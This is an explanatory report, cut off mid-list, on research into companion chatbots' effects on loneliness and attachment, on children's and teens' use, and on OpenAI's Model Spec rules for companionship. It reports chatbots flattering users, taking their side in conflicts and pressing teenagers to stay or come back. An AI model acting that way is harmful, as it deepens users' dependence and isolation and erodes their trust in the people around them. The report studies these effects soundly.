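After the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because the warm chatbots had lost some of their appeal and people had grown to like the cold ones more. Warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit also shrank over the month. People felt less understood as the weeks went by, especially by the warmer versions.

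The researchers measured wanting mainly by asking people each week whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. Agreement rose by about 2 points a week overall, and faster with the warmer versions. The table shows how much higher the warmer versions scored than the colder ones, in points out of 100.

| What people reported | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---:|
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
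| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 |
| Finding it engaging | 7.4 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Liking it | 5.4 |
| Relying on it | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Finding it helpful | 0.2 |

People got more attached to the warmer versions but did not find them more useful. The result in the last row could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from about −1.9 to 2.3.

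The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could leave or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high after a month as after one session. But the goodbyes don't measure affection alone, since politeness might explain many of them and they were also common with the coldest version of the chatbot.

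Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether each person's liking and wanting of the chatbot rose or fell. Both rose for 45% and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. For the remaining 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a signal of "dependency formation".

That name overstates the finding. The study measured wanting with a single statement about feeling sad, and most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. People can be sad to lose something they had begun to enjoy less. The method also sorts people by the direction of change, so the 23% includes anyone whose liking fell and whose sadness rose, however slightly. All of this is far milder than the inability to cope without a chatbot that Sharma and colleagues looked for in conversations with Claude.

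The comparison between versions is more informative because people were assigned to them at random. The reported odds suggest that about 20 in every 100 people with colder versions showed this pattern. With warmer versions, roughly four more in every 100 did, or about one more in every 23. When people discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot, rather than politics with a cold one, one more in every 11 showed it.

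Attachment peaked at a warmth dose of about 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers then scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the median 2025 model was about as warm as a dose of 0.28. If that is right, ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the level at which people became most attached.

### Evidence that chatbots help

People who feel lonely often feel better after talking to a chatbot. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) found that companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. According to a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), that person was a stranger, and the companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant. The relief also appeared over a week of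 use, and it seems to come from feeling heard. This is evidence of benefit, and a hedonist would count it in full. But it concerns how people feel around the time of the conversation, and most people who worry about loneliness are thinking of a longer period.

A trial at the University of British Columbia looked for a more lasting effect. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted another first-year student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but at the end of the two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by about 9%. The researchers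 had registered their plan in advance (Li, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*), so they had less room to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

The human partners may have had an unfair advantage. According to the review, which seems to describe the same trial, the students texting each other had first met briefly in person, and Sam may not have remembered earlier sessions. Students also have plenty of people around them, and Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, thinks chatbots might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

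Another small trial found no lasting effect. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults to use the companion app Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. With so few people, the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

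The clearest lasting benefit comes from an app with a narrower purpose. In a six-week study described in the review, college students who received a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who did not. Together with the other trials, this suggests that a companion's purpose matters. But students who receive a new wellness app may also expect to feel better, and comparing them with students who have no app does not control for that expectation.

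A comforting chatbot can also harm users in ways they do not connect with it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that people who used a sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than people who used a neutral one. Users of the neutral chatbot felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. Among users of the sycophantic one, the gap was 0.13 points. One explanation the researchers offer is that users who discussed a conflict with a chatbot that took their side came away thinking worse of the other person. When participants could choose among sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, 55% chose the sycophantic one.

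### A year of use

Trials of a few weeks cannot show what happens to someone who uses a companion chatbot for a year. Some studies follow people for that long, but those people chose to use chatbots, so the studies are weaker evidence about causes.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more for company. It is less clear whether using chatbots more predicts later loneliness. Increased use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but it did not significantly predict a decline on a broader and more stable measure of social connection. Dunn says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that turning to AI can potentially make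 loneliness worse. Her caution is warranted because the two measures gave different results and she and Folk call their analysis exploratory.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier involvement with chatbots at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, but the study found an indirect link through time spent with people in person. Someone whose involvement was one standard deviation higher at the second survey spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and each standard deviation of time in person went with about 0.15 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplied together, these give an indirect link between heavier involvement and lower well-being of roughly 0.02 standard deviations, which is tiny.

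The order of events is also uncertain, because the researchers measured time spent with people in person only at the second survey, alongside chatbot use and well-being. People who lost touch with friends during the year might have turned to Character.AI afterwards. In addition, 63% of the original group did not take the second survey, and those who had used chatbots most intensively were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues used a standard statistical correction for dropout, but it cannot account for differences the researchers did not measure.

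Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study in which Reddit posts by Replika users contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. The university presents this as one of the first causal studies of long-term effects. But when the same researchers interviewed 18 users of AI companions, they heard that people often turned to the companions during grief or after a break-up. Unless the comparison groups had suffered similar losses, some of the extra distress may have come from the losses that led people to Replika.

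### How an average of zero can hide harm

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot for a month. Ten see their well-being fall by half a standard deviation, which is a noticeable change, 50 see it rise by a tenth of a standard deviation, and 40 see no change. The losses and gains each total 5 standard deviations, so the average effect is zero. A newspaper could truthfully report that the chatbot had no effect on average, even though well-being changed for 60 of the 100 people.

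The same arithmetic applies to the emotional health result in Kirk and colleagues' trial. If the warmer versions had made one person in a hundred worse by a full standard deviation and affected nobody else, the average would have moved by 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for the trial to detect. Pew estimated that more than 25 million American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and one in a hundred of them would be more than 250,000 people.

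Researchers cannot identify the people a chatbot has harmed by looking for participants who got worse, because some people get worse in any month and nobody can observe how the same person would have done without the chatbot. They can instead choose a group in advance, such as people with few friends, and test whether the chatbot affects that group differently. This takes much larger trials, because each group contains only some of the participants.

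There are clues about who is vulnerable, but no reliable profile yet. Fang and colleagues found more emotional dependence at the end of the month among people who had used companion apps before, and more loneliness among people who tended to avoid their own emotions. Older participants were also slightly more dependent, although young people are usually seen as the ones at risk. These results were exploratory and covered many characteristics, so some may be due to chance. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the same people might have become lonelier anyway.

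Users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). This is an association, and such people have reasons for low well-being unrelated to AI. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) lists age, attachment style and patterns of use among the factors that seem to change the effect.

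In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, by contrast, people who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a bigger effect on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano say this may be cause for concern, but the reported effects were mostly good. These people's social health scores did not change to match, so they may have been mistaken about the benefit. Initial loneliness did not predict who would see Replika as humanlike.

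Trials are poorly suited to detecting the rarest and worst outcomes. If a chatbot contributed to the suicide of one user in 100,000, a trial with 2,000 people would most likely include no such deaths. Researchers also monitor their participants. Kirk and colleagues gave theirs a button to end a session and alert the team, which someone using a companion app alone does not have. The trials therefore do not contradict the lawsuits over users' deaths, and rules about how chatbots respond to suicidal users should not depend on trials first finding an average effect.

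### Using the results in a standard

No trial described here randomly assigned people to different amounts of daily use, so none supports a particular limit in minutes. The three-hour warnings that some US states require may still be sensible, but these studies don't provide evidence for them. A trial could test a limit by asking half of a group of heavy users to cut their time and comparing them with the rest. If those who cut down became less lonely, that would be much better evidence than a correlation between loneliness and time.

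The results more strongly support a rule about how long companies should test chatbots. A company that asks people to compare single replies learns what they like in the first session, which is when warmth was most appealing in Kirk and colleagues' study. A standard could require companies to compare a friendlier version with a plainer one for at least a month before releasing it, and to measure both whether people like it and whether they become attached to it. People could support this standard without agreeing on a theory of well-being, since even someone who equates well-being with pleasure should want to know that the pleasure fades.

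Such a standard could also require companies to report how many people got substantially worse with each version, separately for groups the companies had named in advance. It would still need to set a limit on that number. One extra person in every 11 with a pattern of rising sadness and fading enjoyment might be acceptable if the pattern usually passes within weeks, but alarming if it often turns into dependence that stops people from coping alone. Kirk and colleagues followed people for a month, which is too short to tell which of these happens.

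## What do children and teenagers need that adults do not?

The people in the trials of ChatGPT, Replika and the warmer and colder chatbots were adults, who had already learned most of what they know about getting on with others. Owen, at 50, knows how to make up with his brother after a quarrel, even if he keeps putting it off. If he were 13 and spent the same hour with a chatbot every night, he might go to bed just as cheerful and cope just as well during an outage. But he could still be worse off, because he may never have made up after a serious quarrel and would be getting less practice at it.

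People may notice when an adult stops phoning his friends, but a child who is failing to learn how to keep a friend can look for years like any other shy child. What a child could fail to learn also depends on age, because a toddler, a ten-year-old and a sixteen-year-old are learning different things.

### Early childhood

Children under six are forming attachments to their caregivers and learning to tell real from pretend. They meet chatbots mostly through voice assistants and talking toys. Prinstein (2025), chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association (APA), argues that this is a concern in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. He argues that early brain growth depends on small verbal and nonverbal responses from caregivers, which chatbots cannot yet reproduce well enough. Young children also readily believe that objects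 have minds, and a teddy bear that knows a child's name and answers her questions seems far more like it has one than a cartoon does.

Prinstein cites studies in which children believed that robot playmates had feelings and deserved fair treatment. In one, five-year-olds cared about their reputation with a robot watching them, and in another, a talking doll swayed children's moral judgements. These studies show that a toy can influence a child, but not that it weakens the child's bond with a parent. Prinstein himself calls the consequences of such interference "unknown, but likely damaging".

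Prinstein also accepts that a toy designed around children's development could help them learn. Good teachers of young children use scaffolding, which means they give a lot of help at first and less as the child succeeds. Programmes such as *Sesame Street* do this too, and research supports their effect on literacy. A chatbot that gives a complete answer every time does the opposite. Toy makers also have to decide what happens if a child tells the toy that an adult is hurting her, and Prinstein says few have adequately considered this.

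There is strong evidence of how much children this age need responsive adults, but very weak evidence of how a chatbot toy affects them over several years.

### Middle childhood

Between about seven and the start of puberty, children learn to write, to persist with hard work, to judge whether a source is reliable and to keep friends. A chatbot can explain fractions to a child for the fifth time without getting impatient, but it can also do the child's homework.

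Many children under 13 use chatbots, even though 13 is the usual minimum age. The child-safety group Common Sense Media commissioned a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for its report *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of those aged 9 to 12, 58% had used a chatbot, and 17% used some form of AI every day. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for US children's doctors, cites research in which only 20.5% of 10-to-12-year-olds used generative AI apps. The two figures are compatible because the lower one excludes use in a web browser.

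Most children who use these apps spend very little time on them. The average is two to three minutes a day, according to Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina who studied app use (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2026). But a small group, particularly preteens and young teenagers, sometimes spend several hours a day on them at weekends. An average would hide this group, just as it can hide the adults whom a chatbot harms.

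Many children misunderstand what they are talking to. Only 35% of those Common Sense Media surveyed knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. Among chatbot users, 17% had seen something they felt was wrong or unsuitable for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult. These figures combine ages 9 to 17, so they may understate or overstate the problem for the youngest.

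Younger pupils may also be more likely than older ones to use AI when they are upset. The Jed Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among young people, collected data from more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. High school students used AI more overall, but middle school students, who are mostly 11 to 14, were more likely to use it when sad, stressed or lonely. All of the schools were enrolled in the foundation's programmes, so they may not be typical. There are reasonable surveys of how children this age use AI, but almost no research on how it affects them.

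### Early and late adolescence

According to Prinstein, the brain regions that make attention and approval from peers feel rewarding mature quickly at puberty, while the prefrontal cortex, which helps with impulse control and planning, is not fully mature until the mid-twenties. A chatbot that is always available and nearly always agrees gives teenagers approval, and they are less able than adults to stop using it.

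He also worries that a chatbot that never takes offence gives people no practice with the minor conflicts and misunderstandings that teach empathy and compromise. Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, says in ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) that teenagers learn to resolve conflicts, set boundaries and see another person's point of view largely through emotionally charged dealings with friends, partners and family. Prinstein describes a cycle in which a teenager who finds people difficult retreats to a chatbot, gets less practice, finds people more difficult and retreats again.

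The cycle is plausible, but his evidence for it is mostly indirect. He says that every hour with a chatbot is an hour in which a teenager is not developing social skills with people. The same is true of an hour with a novel, and it matters only if the teenager would otherwise have spent the hour with someone. He also cites research in which teenagers who got on well with their peers had less depression, better jobs and longer lives decades later. Some of those teenagers probably had easier temperaments or calmer homes, which would have helped them anyway.

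Early and late adolescents differ enough that a single set of rules for "teens" is awkward. An eleven-year-old who believes a chatbot loves her needs different things from it than a sixteen-year-old asking about contraception. The American Academy of Pediatrics considers early adolescents potentially more vulnerable to design features such as flattery, because they are still working out who they are. Older teenagers are closer to running their own lives and have a stronger claim to keeping their conversations private from their parents.

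In June 2026 guidance on patients under 15, the AAP tells doctors that "avoid all chatbots" is unrealistic and probably unhelpful advice, since search engines, games and social media now include them. It says chatbots may let young adolescents practise for relationships and share feelings without being judged, and may help those with limited English or autism to communicate. It also refers doctors to a review in its journal *Pediatrics* that treats early childhood, middle childhood and adolescence separately. The benefits the review discusses include personalised learning and creative expression, and the risks include mistaking AI for a friend or caregiver.

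The AAP's warning signs are mostly changes in the rest of the child's life, such as disturbed sleep, dropped activities, withdrawal from people and talk of an AI friend. Most of these are sensible signs, because parents can see them without reading the chats, but talk of an AI friend would flag many children who are fine.

### The APA's advisory of June 2025

The APA's June 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescent well-being defines adolescence as ages 10 to 25 and warns that age is an imperfect marker of maturity or psychological competence. This unusually wide age range includes both children too young to hold an account on most chatbots and young adults.

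In Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?*, a psychologist on the APA's panel explains its recommendations. The main one is that companies should design for teenagers from the beginning, because companies that build for adults end up adding protections years later. This means working with experts on teen development and limiting both harmful content and features that keep young people on the product for longer. Companies should also make problems easy to report, protect teenagers' data and images, and remind them regularly that a chatbot can be wrong and cannot replace a professional. The panel also wants schools to teach how AI works and governments to fund more research.

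The APA asks for healthy boundaries around simulated relationships. In a passage quoted in *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (Gallagher, 2025), it warns that teenagers may not be able to tell a chatbot's "simulated empathy" from real understanding, and may therefore be too easily influenced by characters that present themselves as friends or mentors.

These recommendations rest more on what psychologists know about adolescents than on tests of chatbots, and the panel member writes that "we are still learning." Companies would also have to make the hardest decisions themselves. The advisory recommends setting boundaries, for example, but a company would still have to decide whether its chatbot may tell a 15-year-old that it missed her.

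### What surveys of minors count

The best figures on young people asking chatbots for mental-health advice come from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, *JAMA Pediatrics*, 2026). In a nationally representative survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for such advice. Of those who had, 42.8% did so at least monthly, 91.7% found the advice somewhat or very helpful, and 63.3% had told nobody about it.

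"Mental health advice" may be less clinical than it sounds. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among Adolescents* (McBain, 2025) defined it as "advice or help when feeling sad, angry, or nervous", which covers much of ordinary teenage life. In that survey, conducted earlier in 2025, 13.1% of adolescents had used generative AI for such advice, so use seems to have grown quickly within the year.

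Older respondents were much more likely to seek this advice. The odds for those aged 18 to 21 were 3.65 times the odds for those aged 12 to 14. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not, so if 10% of the younger group had asked a chatbot, about 29% of the older group would have, not 36.5%. People who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were also more likely to have asked a chatbot, so many young people seem to use chatbots alongside professional help.

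Two other surveys covered teenagers' use of chatbots for companionship. *How Teens Use and View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports on a survey of Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Common Sense Media, 2025) reports on a survey of 1,060 teenagers of the same ages, according to Robb, who presented the results for the group. The table shows how much the share of teenagers who use chatbots this way depends on what the researchers counted.

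| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Pew Research Center | US teenagers, 13–17 | Having casual conversations with a chatbot | 16% |
| McBain and colleagues | US adolescents and young adults, 12–21 | Asking a chatbot for mental-health advice | 19% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US teenagers, 13–17 | Using AI companions socially, including for role-play and conversation practice | 33% |
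| Common Sense Media, 2026 | US children who use AI, 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% |
| The Jed Foundation, 2026 | Students in its school programmes | Using AI when sad, stressed or lonely | Nearly 60% |

The last figure is the easiest to misread because it can include students who used AI while stressed but did not seek comfort from it, such as a student who was stressed about an exam and asked ChatGPT to explain photosynthesis. When the foundation asked about using AI for companionship, just over one in ten said yes.

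In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, 72% of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion. This is the most widely quoted number, but it may be too high. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi suggests that some teenagers thought the question covered any chatbot, according to Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*. In the same survey, 46% of teenagers saw companions mainly as tools, and 80% of users spent more time with real friends than with companions.

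The numbers are even larger when surveys ask students about people they know as well as themselves. KUNR's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 high school students by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. Nearly one in five said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with AI. If one student tells a class of thirty about such a relationship, all thirty can truthfully say yes, so the figure does not measure the share of teenagers who have had one. The American Academy of Pediatrics puts the share who have used companions for romantic or flirtatious interactions at 8%.

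### The missing evidence on causes

Children who use AI more are lonelier on average. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. The Jed Foundation found that students who used AI for emotional support or company had worse mental health and were more likely to have had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide.

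Neither result shows that chatbots cause the distress, as Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed research, says in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Students who are already unhappy may be more likely to turn to AI. Maheux told NPR that preliminary data suggest both that unhappy children seek out chatbots and that the chatbots may make things worse. She and her colleagues have a forthcoming study of middle school students.

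The existing trials are of limited help. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) describes a review of chatbot studies with people aged 15 to 39, which found small reductions in depression, anxiety and stress. Chatbots with scripted answers had more consistent effects than generative ones. But most of that age range is adult, and a programme meant to improve mental health is a different product from a companion chatbot that a 13-year-old talks to. The AAP concludes that there is not enough evidence to say whether chatbots help young people's mental health.

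Nobody seems to have run a trial that would settle how chatbots that act like friends affect children. Few parents or ethics boards would agree to give lonely 12-year-olds such a chatbot in an experiment. A trial would be easier to justify with teenagers who already use chatbots, if half of them got a version that was equally helpful but did not act like a friend. It would still have to run for a long time, because the main fear is that children will fail to learn something over several years, which a four-week trial could not detect.

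### Young adults and older adults

None of this development is complete at 18. Young adults are leaving home, making new friends and often living among strangers for the first time. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted for the polling company Gallup. A third had used AI as a companion, but about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of the companion users must have had one too. Those who used AI for company were lonelier than those who did not, and again the researchers could not say why.

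The evidence on causes is better for young adults than for younger people because university students often take part in trials. In the University of British Columbia trial, texting another student eased loneliness, but chatting with a bot did not. This suggests that young adults surrounded by potential friends may miss an opportunity when they turn to a chatbot.

An 85-year-old whose friends have died may have no such opportunity to lose. If she cannot easily leave the house, a chatbot may fill hours she would otherwise spend alone. But her family might also visit less because she has it, which would be a serious loss even if she never found out the reason. Her judgement may be as good as ever, or she may have early dementia and believe the chatbot is her late sister.

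There is much less evidence about older people. Few of them use chatbots for emotional support, and the month-long ChatGPT trial found only exploratory evidence that older participants became more dependent. This does not justify assuming that older adults are safe because they are mature or that they need protection because they are old.

### The dispute over simulated friendship

People who want firm limits for minors object mainly to chatbots that act as friends, partners or therapists. Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika. Prinstein argues that AI systems designed for adults are fundamentally inappropriate for young people. His example is a chatbot telling a teenager that its parents are calling it to dinner and that she should come back in half an hour. It is hard to think of any benefit to children that depends on a chatbot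 saying this.

The argument for setting limits before the evidence is complete is that a company can later relax limits that prove unnecessary, but a teenager who needed them and went without cannot have the years from 12 to 16 again. Supporters can also point to tests of general chatbots. Education Week (2025) reports that researchers who held thousands of test conversations concluded that the chatbots do not reliably respond safely to teenagers' mental-health questions and tend to act as fawning listeners.

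But limits can also do harm that is hard to undo. A teenager who is being abused, or who is gay and has parents who would throw him out, may have nobody at home he can safely ask. In a Jed Foundation and Surgo Health survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, 12% had used generative AI for their mental health, and 65% of those users said they turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Young people were two to three times more likely to have used it this way if their caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or if they did not know professional help was possible.

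Etzioni's *What kids tell chatbots but not you* cites a finding that one in eight children who used chatbots said they did so because they had no one else to talk to. Among vulnerable children, the figure was nearly one in four.

These numbers show that some young people need someone to talk to, but not that the chatbot met that need. The Jed Foundation says young people turn to AI because other options feel out of reach, not because it works well. The 65% also comes from a small group of about 160 people (12% of 1,300). Even so, a rule that takes away a poor source of help without providing a better one could leave young people worse off.

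Privacy matters for the same reason. In a 2025 survey of minors by Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, 31% had used chatbots to talk about romantic feelings or relationships and 26% had asked about puberty or sexual health, according to Education Week (2026). Many of them would not have asked if their parents received a copy of the conversation. Both supporters and opponents of limits can cite the finding that 63% of young people who sought mental-health advice from a chatbot had told nobody. Supporters can argue that no adult is in a position to notice bad advice, and opponents that many young people might stop asking if they lost their privacy. Jonathan Cantor, one of the researchers, draws the first conclusion in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), and urges adults to start conversations about it.

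Most of the help that opponents of limits want to keep does not require a simulated friendship, so the two sides are closer than they seem. Moore, Kelly and Dvir (2026), in *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support*, describe an invented girl who lies awake at 2 a.m. worrying about a friend, types that she is too stressed to sleep and feels calmer after 20 minutes. A chatbot can calm her without claiming to have a childhood, to love her or to miss her when she is away. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmth increased adults' attachment to the chatbot without making it noticeably more helpful. If teenagers respond the same way, they would lose little under a rule against pretended friendship. But nobody has shown that they do, and a 14-year-old in trouble may stop using a chatbot that seems cold at first.

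The hardest case is a teenager who seems to be helped by the friendship itself. Scientific American's *Teens Are Flocking to AI Chatbots. Is this Healthy?* argues that a companion can provide company and social practice for someone who is marginalised or isolated. It cites a Stanford study of students who used Replika, in which 3% felt that it had directly helped them avoid suicide. The students were reporting their own impressions and the study had no comparison group, but nobody should dismiss the possibility that it helped. A rule might allow for such teenagers by permitting warmth and sympathy while forbidding romance, claims to be human and pleas to stay. It would still take something away from a boy who wants the chatbot to say that it is his best friend, and the evidence does not yet show whether that is good for him.

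Most parents would use the information from parental controls well, but some would use it in ways that endanger their child. A sensible rule would let parents set limits on time and features without giving them transcripts, and would direct a teenager who reports abuse to someone outside the home.

### Respecting and protecting adults

Adults have a stronger claim to decide for themselves. Owen knows more about his life than the company does, and he bears most of the consequences if he is wrong. People let other adults drink, move to remote islands and marry unsuitable partners, all of which can make someone lonelier than a chatbot would. An adult who has thought about it and prefers an evening with Replika to one at the pub isn't obviously making a mistake. He may reasonably feel insulted if the chatbot keeps reminding him that it isn't real and that he should see his friends.

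This argument limits what anyone may do to Owen, so it gives the company no right to pressure him. A rule against chatbots begging users not to log off would remove that pressure and still leave him free to stay as long as he likes. Many protections for adults work this way, so people who dislike paternalism can support them.

Other protections override what an adult wants at the time, so they need a stronger justification, usually that the person's ability to choose is impaired. Someone in a manic episode may believe that a chatbot has revealed a secret mission to her, and agreeing with her would not respect her autonomy. Someone who is suicidal may later be glad that the chatbot refused to help them end their life. Adults can also ask in advance for limits on themselves, as when a man who keeps chatting until four in the morning asks the app to stop at midnight. Enforcing that limit puts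 his earlier choice ahead of his wish to keep chatting.

It is hard to know who needs protecting. People can become more or less vulnerable over time, for example after a divorce or a change of medication, and a company can detect this only by analysing intimate conversations. The company will also make many mistakes, because serious problems are rare. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe dependency in about 0.26% of conversations with Claude. Suppose a company had a tool that caught 90% of such conversations and wrongly flagged only 2% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 234 and wrongly flag about 1,995, so nearly nine in ten of its warnings would be mistaken. That error rate might be acceptable if the chatbot responded to a warning by asking how the user was sleeping, but it would be intolerable if the chatbot locked the account.

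### The line at 18

A cut-off at 18 gives too much protection to some people and too little to others. It treats a level-headed 17-year-old who lives on her own like a 13-year-old, and a lonely 18-year-old in his first week at university like Owen. According to McBain and colleagues' figures, the young people most likely to ask a chatbot for mental-health advice are those just over 18. The APA's range of 10 to 25 reflects this, but it cannot simply replace 18. If an immature prefrontal cortex were enough to justify firm limits, those limits would have to apply to 24-year-olds, who can vote, marry and join the army.

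The line still has advantages. Everyone knows where it is, it matches much of the law, and applying it doesn't require testing each teenager's maturity, which would be intrusive and probably unreliable. Companies already struggle to establish users' ages. Some now estimate them from account data and behaviour, so some adults will get the version of a chatbot meant for teenagers, and vice versa.

Making fewer changes to protections at 18 would help. Those that a 17-year-old cannot turn off, such as rules against a chatbot flirting or presenting itself as a best friend, could stay on by default for an 18-year-old, who would be free to turn them off. Protections could also loosen in stages before then, so that a 16-year-old has more privacy than a 12-year-old. An adult wrongly taken for a teenager would lose little if the mistake were easy to correct. A few rules, such as not coaching anyone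 on how to attempt suicide, need no age limit.

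## What rules have companies written for their own chatbots?

OpenAI also treats teenagers and adults differently. Its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave, has rules for every user and, since December 2025, a set of Under-18 Principles for those aged 13 to 17.

Users and outside developers cannot override OpenAI's "root" rules, but they can change a default by asking for something else. For example, the rule against abuse is a default, so ChatGPT should insult a user who asks for a roast, but no request should get it to help build a bomb. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Under-18 Principles add safeguards on top of the hard rules. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target that its models do not yet fully meet, and usually tries to keep it no more than three months ahead of them. A reply that breaks a rule may therefore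 result from a mistake in training, or from a rule that the models have not yet been fully trained to follow.

### What OpenAI asks for with adults

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) added a root rule headed "Respect real-world ties". It allows for a user seeing the chatbot as a companion, but forbids any relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". The rule resembles the test of whether a chatbot displaces other people and is just as hard to apply from a chat alone.

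Sample replies illustrate the rule. If a user confides that he is developing romantic feelings for the chatbot, it should answer warmly that this is okay as long as he isn't withdrawing from what matters in his life, but it should not say that it feels a special connection too. If a user wants to stop talking to all her friends because they never understand her, it should suggest telling them how she feels, and must not offer itself as the alternative. If someone asks whether to leave a boyfriend, it should help them think it through and leave the decision to them. If a user feels lonely tonight, it should offer sympathy and a chance to talk, but should not say it wishes it could hold them or claim that talking to them makes it happy.

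The samples leave some cases open. OpenAI forbids the chatbot to flirt first, but that rule does not cover how it should respond when an adult flirts with it. In the sample about romantic feelings, the bad reply both returns the user's feelings and claims an exclusive bond, so it is unclear whether either would be acceptable alone.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say the rule discourages anything that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, which is stricter than the rule's own text. The text applies only when human relationships suffer. That seems better, because turning to a chatbot for comfort is emotional reliance, and the approved reply to the lonely user invites a little of it.

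Another root rule forbids the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania. The chatbot should acknowledge what a person feels without endorsing a false belief behind it. In one example, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply offers no flights and suggests rest and talking to a professional or a loved one. OpenAI is therefore willing to override an adult's request when the user's judgement seems impaired, even based on a single message.

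OpenAI also says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The effect of this rule depends on what counts as beneficial. A hedonist would probably count most of Owen's hours with the chatbot, since Owen usually goes to bed in a better mood, while someone who thinks Owen needs his brother more than a good mood might count very few.

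### The Under-18 Principles

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments for users aged 13 to 17. One is that the chatbot should put their safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals such as the user's freedom. OpenAI otherwise tries to maximise that freedom within safe limits. An adult's wish to continue a violent role-play might therefore count for more than a 14-year-old's.

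The chatbot should also promote real-world support by encouraging offline relationships and pointing teenagers to resources they can trust. This goes further than the main rule for adults, which requires the chatbot to avoid undermining relationships. Encouraging them is a positive standard of the kind Laukkonen and colleagues want, although OpenAI presents it as a protection.

The commitment to "treat teens like teens" means neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults, but it doesn't define the boundary between the two. A 17-year-old asking about contraception might find a suggestion to talk to her mother condescending, while a 13-year-old might need it.

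Finally, OpenAI wants the chatbot to be transparent about what users can expect from it. For instance, it should make clear that it can offer information and guidance but cannot replace real-world care.

OpenAI lists six topics that call for extra care:

- self-harm and suicide
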